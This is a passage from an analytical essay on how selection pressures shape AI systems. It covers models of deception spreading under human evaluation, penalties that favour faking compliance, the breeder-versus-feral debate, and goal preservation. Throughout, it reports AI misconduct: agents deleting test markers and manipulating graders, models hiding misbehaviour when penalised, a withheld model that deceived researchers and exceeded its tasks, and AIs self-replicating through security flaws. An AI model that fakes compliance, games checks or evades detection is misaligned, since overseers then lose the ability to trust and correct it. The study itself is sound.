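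When the two programs are equally common, the covariance of relative fitness and usefulness is −0.0017, so by the Price equation, average usefulness falls by 0.0017 in one generation. No program has to intend this. A program may flatter people simply because its ancestors did and received more computing power for it.

In Harris's theorem, given η-locking and bounded fitness, usefulness and deception both converge to their maximum, so the loss of usefulness is temporary but the deception stays. Harris assumes that programs inherit the two traits independently, so some program eventually combines the highest level of both. In the example, that program would have fitness 1.0 + 0.20 = 1.20 and would displace the one with 1.15. Harris does not model the case in which deception uses up capacity that useful work needs. It might then be impossible for a program to have the highest level of both traits,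 and the population's usefulness could remain at 0.95.

Harris proposes to remedy this by taking human judgement out of reproduction. If computing power depends on an automatic measure, such as the score on a well-defined task, a program gains nothing by charming or misleading people, so selection for those skills disappears. Harris accepts that reward hacking would still be possible.

The remedy helps less if fooling a test and fooling a person are similar skills. Lo and Zhao point to an agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine whose task was to stop hallucinating tool use (claiming to have run tools it had not run). It got a perfect score by deleting the markers the test relied on. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes a larger case from the summer of 2026, when OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 agents a cybersecurity evaluation. The agents devoted much of their activity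 to understanding or manipulating the grading system instead of solving the tasks. Nobody has established how they acquired that behaviour, so the case is not evidence of Harris's mechanism, but it suggests that agents are prone to manipulate automatic graders too.

Better tests may reduce the problem, as the hidden grades in AIDE² probably did. A more basic difficulty is that an automatic measure can select only for what a machine can score, and nobody has a reliable automatic test of whether advice is wise or a plan is fair. If people leave such qualities out of the measure, selection does nothing to preserve them. If people judge them instead, selection again favors agents that deceive the judges.

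### Punishing bad behaviour

Another response is to cut off computing power to programs that seem to misbehave. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models this with four types of AI. A selfish AI uses all its resources to replicate. A compliant AI gives up some growth, 10% in the paper's example, to do something useful for people. A faking AI is just as selfish but gives up 15% of its growth to look compliant. An escaping AI gives up 20% to copy itself through channels that people do not control. Evaluators misjudge selfish and compliant AIs 10% of the time, and they reduce the growth of any AI they judge selfish by a fixed penalty. The growth of each type, relative to an unpunished selfish AI, is then as follows.

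| Penalty | Selfish | Compliant | Faking | Escaping | Type that wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Selfish |
| 30% | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Compliant |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Faking |

Compliant AIs do best only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. Selfish AIs still do better if the penalty is weaker than that. If it is stronger, compliant AIs lose so much to wrongful punishment that AIs that fake compliance do better. Lo and Zhao compare this result with an experiment in which researchers penalised models for misbehaviour that was visible in their reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models kept misbehaving but hid it.

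Accuracy matters more than severity in this example. By the same formulas, lowering the error rate from 10% to 5% removes the upper limit on the penalty, so any penalty above about 11% works. But if an AI needs fewer resources to look compliant than to be compliant, no penalty can make compliance the better strategy.

Harris assumes that people will always set AIs' fitness, whereas Lo and Zhao also ask what happens when people stop. Suppose that helping people reduces an AI's growth by 5%, and that people no longer favor helpful AIs over selfish ones. After 50 AI generations, or 25 years if each lasts six months, the ratio of helpful to selfish AIs falls to about 8% of its initial value.

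### Growth regret

Harris's theorems describe what happens as time goes to infinity, without giving a timescale. Lo and Zhao measure speed in their model comparing Darwinian, Lamarckian and self-directed evolution. In each generation, the environment rewards one of two actions, the same one for every agent, and only agents that chose it reproduce.

Brennan and colleagues illustrate the consequences with a simple case. In 80% of generations the environment rewards completing a task, and in the other 20% it rewards following a rule of conduct. An individual agent has the best chance of reproducing if it always completes the task. But if all its copies do the same, the lineage dies out the first time the environment rewards following the rule. The lineage grows fastest in the long run if 80% of its copies complete the task and 20% follow the rule, even though each copy then succeeds only 68%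 of the time.

Suppose each successful copy leaves two successors, each unsuccessful copy leaves none, and over five generations the environment rewards the task four times and the rule once. If 80% of a lineage's copies choose the task in each generation and 20% choose the rule, the lineage grows by a factor of 1.6 four times and shrinks to 0.4 of its size once, so it ends up 2.6 times as large. A 90/10 split would make it 2.1 times as large, and a 70/30 split 2.3 times. A lineage that always chose the task would die out in the generation that rewarded the rule.

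Lo and Zhao call the growth that a lineage loses through the wrong division its growth regret:

R = p ln(p / f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p) / (1 − f))

Here p is the probability that the environment rewards the first action, f is the share of the lineage that chooses it, and ln is the natural logarithm. This expression is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how poorly one probability distribution approximates another. If p is 0.7 and f is 0.5, R is about 0.08. Relative to a perfectly matched lineage, where f equals p, this lineage typically shrinks by about 8% per generation and is about a tenth of the size after 28 generations. When f is close to p, regret is roughly proportional to the square of the difference between them, so halving the difference removes about three quarters of the regret.

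### The speed of the three kinds of evolution

To compare speeds, Lo and Zhao let the environment change permanently. In their main example, the probability that the first action pays off rises from 40% to 60%. One agent in 10,000 already behaves in the way that suits the new odds, and the rest still follow the old ones. The table gives the average number of generations the population takes to lose 99% of its initial growth regret.

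| Kind of evolution | What changes in each generation | Generations |
|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | Only the sizes of the lineages | 145 |
| Lamarckian | Agents also learn, closing 10% of the gap to the best behaviour | 22 |
| Self-directed, one variant | Agents also try one variant, which closes up to half of the gap before learning | 6.2 |
| Self-directed, ten variants | Agents try ten variants and keep the best | 3.9 |

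Darwinian evolution is slow mainly because the well-adapted lineage starts out very rare. It grows about 8% faster per generation than the rest, so it takes about 114 generations to become as numerous as they are. Lo and Zhao call this delay the seed penalty. Lamarckian evolution avoids it because the badly adapted agents improve, so others don't have to replace them. After 22 generations of learning, they have closed 90% of the gap, which removes about 99% of the regret.

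The ranking depends on how effective learning is. Lamarckian evolution has a higher long-run speed than Darwinian evolution if

λ > 1 − e^(−Δ)

where λ is the share of the gap that learning closes in each generation and Δ is the growth advantage of the well-adapted lineage. In the example, λ must be more than 7.8%. If it is only 1%, Lamarckian evolution takes 223 generations, longer than natural selection alone. Slow learning gets in the way here. It makes the lineages more alike, which weakens selection between them, and the rest of the improvement then proceeds at the slow pace of learning. Search can compensate, so self-directed evolution is still fast when learning is slow.

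In this model, trying more variants always speeds up adaptation, but by less and less. With twenty variants, adaptation still takes about 3.7 generations, because no variant can close more than half of the gap. If only speed matters, an agent should run as many variants as its computing power allows. Lo and Zhao's example is OpenAI's use of about 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. To save computing power, an agent should run far fewer. When a variant takes a twentieth as much computing power as a round of learning, running five variants uses the least in total if each can close up to half of the gap. On harder problems, where each can close at most a fifth, the best number is three.

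Part of this ranking follows directly from the assumptions. Self-directed agents in the model learn the same way Lamarckian ones do, plus they have a search step that can only help, because every variant moves in the right direction. Real redesign is less reliable, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's weaker children showed. The model shows how much speed an agent gains if its variants move in the right direction and its evaluator can tell which is best.

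### Faster progress towards the wrong target

Lo and Zhao next give the evaluator a wrong target. Suppose the environment rewards the first action 60% of the time, but the evaluator prefers variants that choose it 70% of the time. The agent then approaches 70% as fast as it would otherwise have approached 60%, and trying more variants gets it there sooner. It may pass through the correct 60% on the way. The agent keeps improving by the evaluator's measure, but its true growth regret settles at about 0.023.

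Natural selection can correct the error in this model because the environment, not the evaluator, determines which agents reproduce. A lineage that behaves correctly outgrows the misdirected one, but slowly. If it starts as one agent in 10,000, it takes roughly 400 generations to become as numerous as the misdirected one, whereas the misdirected agents get close to their target within ten. Smaller errors last longer because they give the correct lineage less of an advantage. If the evaluator's target is 65%, for example, the correct lineage takes about 1,700 generations to catch up. If no lineage behaves correctly to begin with, selection cannot correct the error.

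Selection plays a more hopeful role here than in Harris's model, where it amplifies the evaluators' mistakes. Harris's evaluators set fitness themselves by handing out computing power, so a program that fools them multiplies, whereas Lo and Zhao's evaluator only advises the agent on which variant to keep. A company that gives the most computing power to whichever model scores best on its own tests is closer to Harris's case, at least until accidents or dissatisfied customers reveal the tests' mistakes. Even an independent environment would favour only what multiplies in it, which may not be what people want.

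### What the models leave out

The programs in Harris's model do not communicate, form coalitions or adjust their designs to what their rivals and evaluators do. The evaluators do not learn from experience, so the model cannot show whether people would improve at detecting deception faster than programs improve at deceiving. Lineages also cannot merge their code or borrow parts from each other, although Boudry and Friederich expect such borrowing to weaken natural selection. Lo and Zhao's coexistence model lets human responses change as the AI population grows, but most of their analysis of it assumes that AI behaviour adjusts at once to whatever selection favours.

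Lo and Zhao's speed model keeps an agent's learning ability, the reach of its variants and the quality of its evaluator constant across generations. Recursive self-improvement could change all three. If better agents also become better at searching, the model understates how fast self-directed evolution could go, and it cannot show whether the process would speed up or run out of improvements. The model also has no mutation, so natural selection can only spread useful behaviours that already exist in the population.

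The rule that a lineage should match the odds is also fragile. Brennan and colleagues note that it requires every copy to face the same conditions, unsuccessful copies to leave no successors, and the lineage to divide in exact proportions. Copies of one AI model may not divide this way, since the same weights often produce similar behaviour in similar situations. When Lo and Zhao make all the copies in a lineage act together, mixing no longer helps, and selection nearly always favours a single behaviour.

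Nobody has measured the quantities needed to make forecasts with these models, such as how much an AI gains by deceiving its evaluators or how much of a gap one redesign can close. Harris's model also assumes that people set fitness throughout, and Lo and Zhao's speed model assumes that an outside environment does. Neither can show whether people would still set fitness once AI systems could obtain computing power for themselves.

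## Who decides which AI systems multiply, and which traits that favours

For now, AI systems multiply under breeder control, meaning that people decide which systems to copy and by what criteria. Companies choose which models to release, and customers choose which of them to use. The alternative is feral evolution, in which AI systems spread without anyone controlling the copying, like escaped farm animals breeding on their own. Researchers disagree about how close feral evolution is and how much protection breeder control gives in the meantime.

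### Hendrycks's argument

An influential argument that breeder control gives little protection comes from Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Competition among companies and among militaries weakens safety measures, so natural selection may become the dominant force in AI development.
2. Natural selection tends to favour selfish behaviour.
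3. The most influential AI agents will therefore probably be selfish.

An agent is selfish here if its behaviour spreads its own information at the expense of others, even if it has no intentions. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite of cattle, is selfish in this sense. It makes an infected ant climb to the top of a blade of grass, where a grazing animal is likely to eat it, but it bears the ant no malice. Hendrycks would often call an AI selfish in the same sense when it takes over a person's job.

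The first premise starts from Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, which Hendrycks thinks AI development clearly meets. Agents vary because users want different things from them. New agents resemble old ones because developers reuse designs and training data, even when they train a model from scratch. Agents that are more accurate or efficient spread further. Meeting these conditions shows only that selection occurs, and its influence could still be weak compared with what developers want. Hendrycks argues that competition makes it strong. Suppose a company has an AI write advertisements and a person check them. After a year without mistakes, the company drops the checks. Later it gives the AI a bank account and just tells it to run the next campaign. A rival that keeps a person in charge has higher costs and loses customers.

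Hendrycks sees a similar trend in the history of AI. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that its engineers could inspect. The deep learning systems that came later are far more capable, but nobody fully understands how they work. Developers accepted the loss of transparency because the newer systems performed better.

To illustrate the second premise, suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent only not to get caught. The second agent has every option the first has, plus illegal ones it can hide, so it will sometimes do better. Similarly, if an owner has doubts about two agents, the one that runs half the business is more likely to survive than the one that can be removed in a minute. Animals do evolve to cooperate, but mostly with relatives or with partners that can return a favour. Hendrycks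 doubts that such cooperation would protect people from AIs that no longer needed human help.

On this view, it isn't enough for some developers to be careful, because less scrupulous agents from other developers would outcompete theirs. Hendrycks allows that worldwide coordination could stop the process, but it would have to be unprecedented.

### Cowen's objection

The economist Tyler Cowen objected in *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, on his blog Marginal Revolution, that such an extreme conclusion needed a formal model. Evolutionary biology and economics have many formal models, but Hendrycks had offered only verbal arguments.

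Cowen wanted any such model to include two facts. First, people copy and recommend the AIs that please them, so AIs should evolve to please people, at least at first. Few employers want a ruthless assistant. Second, people can set the terms on which AIs work. Economists have long studied how an employer can get good work from someone whose effort is hard to observe, usually by tying pay to results. In theory, the right contract can work as well as constant supervision if the worker doesn't mind risk, though a worker who dislikes risk will shirk somewhat. If AIs shirked altogether, people would stop investing in them, and those AIs would not spread.

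Harris has since modelled the first of these ideas, and the result is less encouraging than Cowen might have hoped, because an AI can please people by deceiving them. A contract has the same problem if the AI can influence how people measure its results.

Cowen's complaint still has force, though. Hendrycks lists usefulness among the traits likely to spread, so the conclusion depends on how strongly selection favours the harmful traits compared with usefulness, which he doesn't estimate.

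### Darwinian spaces and domestication

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but object that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. The broad sense covers any process in which inherited differences affect reproduction, including dog breeding. The narrow sense covers only blind selection, where nobody chooses the winners. The first premise is plausible in the broad sense, but the second is plausible only in the narrow one, so the conclusion does not follow.

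To make the distinction precise, Boudry and Friederich use an idea from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. In a 2009 book, Godfrey-Smith placed evolving populations in a "Darwinian space", whose dimensions measure how closely each one resembles the textbook case. Several of these dimensions matter for AI:

- **Accuracy of copying.** Textbook evolution needs copying that is very good but not perfect. After repair, DNA in complex cells picks up at most about one mutation per ten billion letters in each generation. Computers usually copy files exactly, so most variation in AI has to come from somewhere else, such as deliberate changes by designers.
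- **Smoothness of the fitness landscape.** Evolution can climb step by step if small changes have small effects. Ordinary software is a rugged landscape, because a single misprint can be fatal.
- **The source of success.** In the textbook case, individuals succeed because of their own features. Internet Explorer owed some of its long dominance to Microsoft, which prevented users from removing it. An AI model could likewise spread because its owner also sells a popular operating system.

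Boudry and Friederich give the most weight to another dimension, how much intelligence directs the process. Intelligence can guide which variants arise or which survive, and they think guiding survival matters more. Even if every mutation is random, a breeder who keeps only the gentle puppies will end up with gentle dogs.

People have bred many kinds of dog for obedience and low aggression, and they often kill a dog that attacks someone, or keep it from breeding. All of Lewontin's conditions hold, yet selection has favoured something close to the opposite of selfishness. Boudry and Friederich think AI is in a similar position. OpenAI's staff decided what to build after GPT-4; GPT-5 did not come from GPT-4 making varied copies of itself and competing in the wild. The staff had every reason to weed out models that seemed deceitful or power-hungry.

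Domesticated AI systems can still be dangerous, as the two philosophers point out. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI systems to kill. Domestication is also a matter of degree. Most house cats choose their own mates, so biologists often regard them as only partly domesticated. Anthropic's Claude models may be becoming only partly domesticated too, since they now lead some of the research on their successors, although people still decide which models to release.

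### Selecting for what sells

The reply to Hendrycks therefore depends on what the breeders want. Companies want to sell their models, and Boudry and Friederich argue that this doesn't have to make the models dangerous. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers avoid airlines they don't trust and regulators punish lapses. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed serious security failures at Pan Am, and the resulting lawsuits helped bankrupt the airline. Nuclear power is now among the safest sources of energy, although critics once predicted that competition would erode reactor safety.

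A plane crash, however, is impossible to hide, and customers are among the victims. If an AI agent cheats on a task, its user may never notice. Sometimes the user benefits and someone else is harmed, as with the agent told not to get caught. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge two further differences. Engineers understand AI models far less well than aircraft, and the models can go wrong in many more ways than a reactor can. They think these differences make regulation harder but create no pressure towards selfishness. That seems right for faults that buyers and regulators can see, but a fault they can't see may spread along with a feature they like.

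Figures on how often current models cheat give some idea of what buyers can choose from. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker of its own safety tests. Gray Swan tested AI agents in 25 scenarios and counted the runs in which they cheated.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
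| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The highest cheating rate is almost eighty times the lowest, so selection has plenty of variation to act on. The models that cheat most still sell, which suggests that customers either don't know about the cheating or care more about something else. Google's Flash models, for example, are its faster and cheaper line. If customers choose them for the price, they unintentionally multiply the cheating too.

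But we can't tell from these figures whether cheating is becoming more common. In terms of the Price equation, they measure the trait but not fitness, which here means how fast the use of each model is growing. We would also need to know whether each model's successors cheat as much. The cheating rates of Google's two models differ nearly eightfold, so who built a model is a poor guide to how much it cheats. Rates in test scenarios may also differ a lot from rates in ordinary work.

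### Selecting for what looks safe

Developers also test models before release and can reject those that behave badly. In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to add the model to ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October (The News International, 2026, *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests*). In internal tests the model ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its tasks. But it was expected to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*), so holding it back probably cost OpenAI some business.

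This is domestication much as Boudry and Friederich describe it. OpenAI, as the breeder, noticed a dangerous trait and refused to multiply the model that had it, despite the commercial cost. But this was one decision by one company, and a competitor with lower standards could pick up the customers. Stopping the release also did not end the model's lineage. *OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra After Safety Tests Find Deception* (Davis, 2026) reports that OpenAI planned to use the same base model for further research. Whatever caused the deception could therefore persist in later models unless OpenAI finds and removes it.

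GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests. OpenAI's selection may have removed the tendency to cheat, but selecting only for good behaviour during tests would produce the same result.

Müller and colleagues think this weakness is unavoidable. As AI systems grow more complex, people can judge them only by their outward behaviour, which biologists call the phenotype, and rare catastrophic failures may not show up. If a model passes all of 1,000 independent tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, by a standard rule of thumb. At a million uses a day, that would be 3,000 failures daily.

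In a later essay, *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry replies that breeders have always worked this way, selecting dogs for thousands of years by appearance and behaviour without knowing anything about genes. This is true, but breeding by outward traits has led to nasty surprises even with plants. Boudry and Friederich mention potato varieties that turned poisonous when a dormant gene became active again. Unlike a plant, an AI system might also work out what its breeders are selecting for.

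Boudry and Friederich consider the objection that an advanced, selfish AI might understand how people select AI systems and hide its motives. One of their two answers is that the objection is circular, since the AI must already be selfish to have anything to hide. In Harris's model, however, deception spreads even if no program intends it.

Their other answer is harder to dismiss. For deception to evolve by Darwinian selection, it would have to build up over many generations without the designers noticing and selecting against it, and OpenAI did notice it in GPT-6.1 Astra. How much time designers have to react depends on the length of a generation. The deceptive program in Harris's example needed 66 generations to take over, which would be eleven years if a new model came out every two months. But the software around a model can change much faster. AIDE² went through 99 proposed rewrites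 in eight days.

### Breeder and ecosystem scenarios

In an April 2026 paper, Müller and colleagues discuss evolvable AI, whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can all undergo Darwinian evolution. They contrast a breeder scenario, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, with an ecosystem scenario, in which success depends on an open environment and human control erodes. These correspond to breeder control and feral evolution, respectively. They worry more about what breeding might lead to than about breeding itself.

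Müller and colleagues draw part of their evidence about ecosystems from digital worlds such as Tierra. After parasites appeared there, their hosts evolved resistance, and then new programs evolved that exploited the parasites. Cooperative programs also emerged, and cheats invaded them. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* describes these episodes and the researchers' general conclusion that selfish behaviour is the default when copying, inheritance, variation and selection come together in an ecosystem. The programs were very simple, and nobody had to design these behaviours into them. In nature too, a virus can manipulate a far more intelligent host, as rabies does when it changes the behaviour of mammals in ways that help it spread.

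Breeding AI could lead to an ecosystem because people breed it for intelligence. Breeding cows to give more milk doesn't make them better at escaping, but the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry works, warns that more intelligent AI systems will be better at deceiving people and escaping control. Müller and colleagues also see a trade-off between how useful an AI is and how easily people can control it.

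They add that imperfect control selects for whatever escapes it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose AI programs are copying themselves across the internet and one in 10,000 is hard to detect. Each clean-up deletes 99% of the ordinary programs but only half of the hidden ones, and the survivors multiply until there are as many programs as before. This raises the ratio of hidden to ordinary programs fiftyfold each time, so after three clean-ups about 93% of the programs are hard to detect. In this example, the clean-ups are better than nothing only if they allow time for a more thorough method.

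### Borrowing code

AI might also evolve faster than living things because it does not have to wait for lucky mutations. Bacteria sometimes take up a gene for antibiotic resistance from an unrelated species, and Müller and colleagues expect AI systems to do something similar with software. An AI that can program has access to huge public libraries of code and can work out which pieces would help it survive or spread. Developers already merge models and share adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that give a model a new skill.

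Boudry and Friederich draw the opposite conclusion from the same fact, arguing that borrowing tangles lineages together and so weakens natural selection. The bacterial case suggests that both sides are partly right. When resistance genes pass freely between species, it is hard to tell which lineage of bacteria is winning, but selection for resistance remains just as strong and acts on the gene. If AI agents exchanged code in this way, their family trees might become meaningless while pieces of code still competed to be copied into as many agents as possible. Code that was good at getting adopted could then spread even if it didn't benefit the agents that carried it.

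### A possible major transition

Szathmáry and the biologist John Maynard Smith wrote a book in 1995 about the major transitions in evolution, the rare occasions when life became organised in a new way, such as when single cells joined to form animals and plants. Müller and colleagues think evolvable AI could be another such transition. They see early signs in the modular way AI systems now inherit changes, and in teams of agents that work as a unit.

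Müller and colleagues name two requirements that AI had not yet met. It does not maintain itself, because people provide the electricity and repair the machines, and companies' policies still keep it from evolving without limit. By July they cited new evidence that the second barrier is weak. In separate experiments, AI systems had copied themselves without being explicitly asked to, and had done so by exploiting security flaws in other computers. They accept that this copying did not result from evolution, but they think it makes the move to an ecosystem possible.

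It would help to know where breeding ends and an ecosystem begins. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, suggest asking whether a system can "become a lineage". They would check for five properties:

- The system can create new instances of itself.
- Its prompts, memories, tools or code persist from one version to the next.
- Something varies them, such as fine-tuning or self-modification.
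- Some pressure favours certain variants, whether that is a benchmark score, popularity or the ability to avoid deletion.
- The system can act on the outside world, for example through a web browser or rented servers.

The list applies to a whole agent and its surroundings, so a model that looks harmless when tested alone could have all five properties once someone adds a memory and a cloud account. The list covers breeding as well as feral evolution, because a company could supply them all under close supervision.

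### Boudry's response

Boudry replied in May 2026 that AI remains fully domesticated. His essay appeared in Quillette as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, and an open version, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, quotes the PNAS paper at length. Much of the dispute concerns models whose weights anyone can download. Müller and colleagues point out that countless users, hobbyists and competitors copy and modify such models, and they think this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". A company may select for docility, but a social media platform may then select for whatever keeps people scrolling, and criminals for skill at breaking into computers.

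Boudry answers that selection by many different people is still breeding. Thousands of farmers and dog owners produced the crops and dogs of the Middle Ages. Because their preferences differed, they produced many kinds of dog, and Boudry expects a similar variety of AI systems instead of a single selfish type. An AI that criminals have bred for crime does harm because of what the criminals want.

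People's tastes in AI may vary less than their tastes in dogs. Almost everyone wants a model that is capable, cheap and pleasant to deal with, and these shared preferences push every lineage in the same direction. Boudry is right that this differs from blind selection, but it could still produce a future that nobody chose, as breeding did for the early farmers in Assadi's example.

Boudry also denies that intelligence makes AI harder to control. Programmers have improved chess computers for decades, and programs that easily beat every grandmaster are as easy to control as ever. He argues that a drive to dominate has to come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection. But a chess program can only choose moves, so the example offers no evidence about agents that can rent servers and write software.

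Boudry thinks most of the deception that researchers have found in language models is imitation. The models learned from human writing, so they continue a story about a rogue AI as a human author would. In *What Does AI Want?* he adds that real deception has to benefit the deceiver. A moth whose wings mimic something else survives to pass on its genes, whereas a chatbot's future does not depend on whether it fools anyone. This is a fair description of a single conversation, but if a model gets better ratings by misleading people, and its developer uses those ratings to decide what to train or release next, then its successors do depend on whether it fools people. Boudry's best evidence is that developers tend to retrain models when they find deception, so detected deception puts the model's lineage at a disadvantage.

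In the long run, Boudry expects some AI systems to go feral through accident or malice. He agrees that they would be very hard to eradicate, but he doesn't expect a catastrophe. Computer viruses and security software have been in an arms race for decades without either side winning for good, and parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. People would also have tame AI systems to hunt down the feral ones.

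Neither computer viruses nor parasites resemble feral AI very closely. Computer viruses have mostly relied on human programmers for their improvements, so their record is weak evidence about programs that improve themselves. Parasites usually spare their hosts because they cannot live without them. Feral AI would have the same reason to spare people as long as people ran the power stations and chip factories, but not once machines could run them. That ability is the first of the two requirements that Müller and colleagues consider unmet. Boudry himself mentions that early humans, as an exception, hunted several large animals to extinction, but he replies that those animals had no intelligent allies, whereas people would. Whether those allies would be strong enough and stay loyal depends again on how well people had bred them.

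### Humans and AI as one individual

Both sides assume that people and AI systems form separate lineages, one of which may control the other. The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey questions this assumption in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023). In some major evolutionary transitions, organisms that used to reproduce separately became parts of a single new individual, and Rainey argues that humans and AI could do the same. This would only require giving each child an AI assistant that copies and combines the algorithms of the parents' assistants. Families would then pass on human-AI pairs, and selection could favour the pairs that did best together.

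*Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) describes three routes. In the first, AI systems do not reproduce but shape the conditions in which people live and have children, which changes human evolution without creating a new individual. In the second, AI systems that reproduce by themselves become permanent partners of humans. The third is the inherited assistant. "Autogenic" means that the new component comes from within the lineage, as AI comes from humans. Such components can also break away, as some cancers have. A tumour that spreads among dogs by contact began as one animal's own cells and has since evolved as an independent lineage.

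Evolution through inherited assistants would be slow, because human generations are long. The process Rainey proposes for businesses could be much faster. Companies vary and compete, but they don't normally have offspring. If an AI system contained a company's routines, knowledge and way of making decisions, the owners could copy the system, hire new people to work with it and produce a daughter company that closely resembled the first. Market competition would then favour the combinations of business and AI that reproduced most reliably. Rainey expects these businesses to hire and keep people who do as the AI directs.

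In that case the breeders would be undergoing selection too. Rainey compares humans to the free-living bacteria that became mitochondria, the parts of our cells that supply energy. After joining another microbe, those bacteria lost most of their genes and came under the control of the cell's nucleus. Evolutionary theory doesn't guarantee that the partner that started the process will end up in charge. *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, where Rainey works, is more hopeful and argues that the outcome depends on whether societies guide the process.

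Rainey calls the analysis speculative, and no company yet reproduces in this way. Still, it suggests that people could keep approving every copy of every AI system while competition among companies steadily replaced the people who might have refused. The contrast between breeding and ferality leaves out this possibility.

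## Whether agents would hold their goals fixed and so stop evolving

Selection requires differences among agents, and agents that design their own successors might choose not to introduce new ones. An agent that wants something has a reason to build successors that want the same thing. If every agent succeeded at this, each lineage would keep its original goals, however much it improved in other ways.

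### Why an agent would protect its goals

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009) gives a well-known version of this argument in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 lecture, using the example of a robot that only wants to play chess. If the robot makes its algorithms more efficient, it will play better for the rest of its existence, so it has a strong reason to improve itself. But a change that subtly altered its goal would also last. A future self that preferred checkers might be content, but the robot deciding whether to make the change wants to play chess. Omohundro therefore expects such systems to study themselves carefully before they change anything, to write out their goals explicitly and to guard them.

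Omohundro allows three exceptions. An agent may have an odd goal that refers to its own stored goals, so that it can achieve that goal by rewriting them. A goal may also take up so much memory that the agent benefits from deleting the parts it expects never to use. And an agent in a conflict may gain from adopting a desire for revenge and showing it to its rivals, because they are less likely to attack an agent that would retaliate no matter the consequences. Omohundro's later paper *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) adds two more exceptions, for agents so poor that they accept payment to promote a marketer's products and for defeated agents that would rather keep only some of their goals than be destroyed.

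Omohundro considers such cases rare. They would be more common in a competitive world, since competition produces poverty, threats and defeat. The argument for goal preservation is therefore strongest for an agent with no serious rivals.

### Copying without errors

Digital copying is accurate enough to preserve a goal for a very long time. Suppose a program takes up one terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits, and the copying process gets one bit in 10¹⁵ wrong. The expected number of errors per copy is then

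8 × 10¹² × 10⁻¹⁵ = 0.008

so about one copy in 125 has an error. A checksum catches nearly all of these. It is a short number calculated from the whole file, and a damaged copy almost always gives a different number from the original. If a 32-bit checksum misses one damaged copy in four billion, an error gets through about once in 500 billion copies. Longer checksums do better still.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that competition between things that copy themselves is not enough for much evolution. Lewontin's three conditions are enough for some selection, but complex adaptations need selection to accumulate. Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, lists what that takes:

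- Some entities copy themselves.
- Their traits differ substantially.
- Some leave substantially more copies than others.
- The same traits keep going together with leaving more copies.
- Copies inherit these traits accurately over many generations.
- New individuals frequently make up a significant share of the population.
- All of this continues for many generations.

Companies compete, but they lack the reliable inheritance that evolution needs, because a spin-off may have little in common with its parent. The self-copying companies that Rainey imagines would not have this problem. Self-copying microscopic machines would lack useful variation if their designers encrypted the building instructions so that changing a single bit scrambled all of them. They might also go through too few generations for selection to have much effect. A machine that doubles its numbers each generation reaches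 a billion copies in 30 generations, and once the raw materials are gone, few new machines appear unless old ones die. By comparison, Yudkowsky estimates that a gene with a 3% advantage needs 768 generations to spread.

Software in a data centre is less likely to stop producing new generations, because its operators keep deleting old programs and starting new ones. For AI, Yudkowsky's argument therefore depends mainly on whether the programs vary.

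Accurate copying could preserve human values too. Assadi points out that a book conveys only some of what its author meant, and that human values change partly because people die and their successors disagree with them. Advanced AI systems need not age, and their operators could reset them to an earlier state if their goals drifted. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that an institution run by such systems could pursue almost any set of values, including any mistakes in them, for millions of years or more. It could store whole AI systems in many places and consult or restore them when in doubt, without anyone having to find the part that contains their goals. But the institution would also need enough power to defend itself against any rival. The argument shows that values could last once someone has brought competition under control, but it gives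 much less evidence on whether they would last while competition continues.

### Changes that no checksum catches

An exact copy is no more capable than the original, and agents in competition will want better successors. Bostrom accepts that error correction could make copying errors negligible, but names several other sources of new variants. Digital minds that share mental modules may develop unexpected traits when they combine them. New or enhanced abilities may interact in ways nobody predicted. An agent's character may also change as it matures, learns or takes up new ideas. A checksum can't distinguish good changes from bad ones, so it doesn't work as a safeguard when an agent changes on purpose. Bostrom thinks preventing all such variants might require a completely static society, with no experiments, enhancement or reorganisation.

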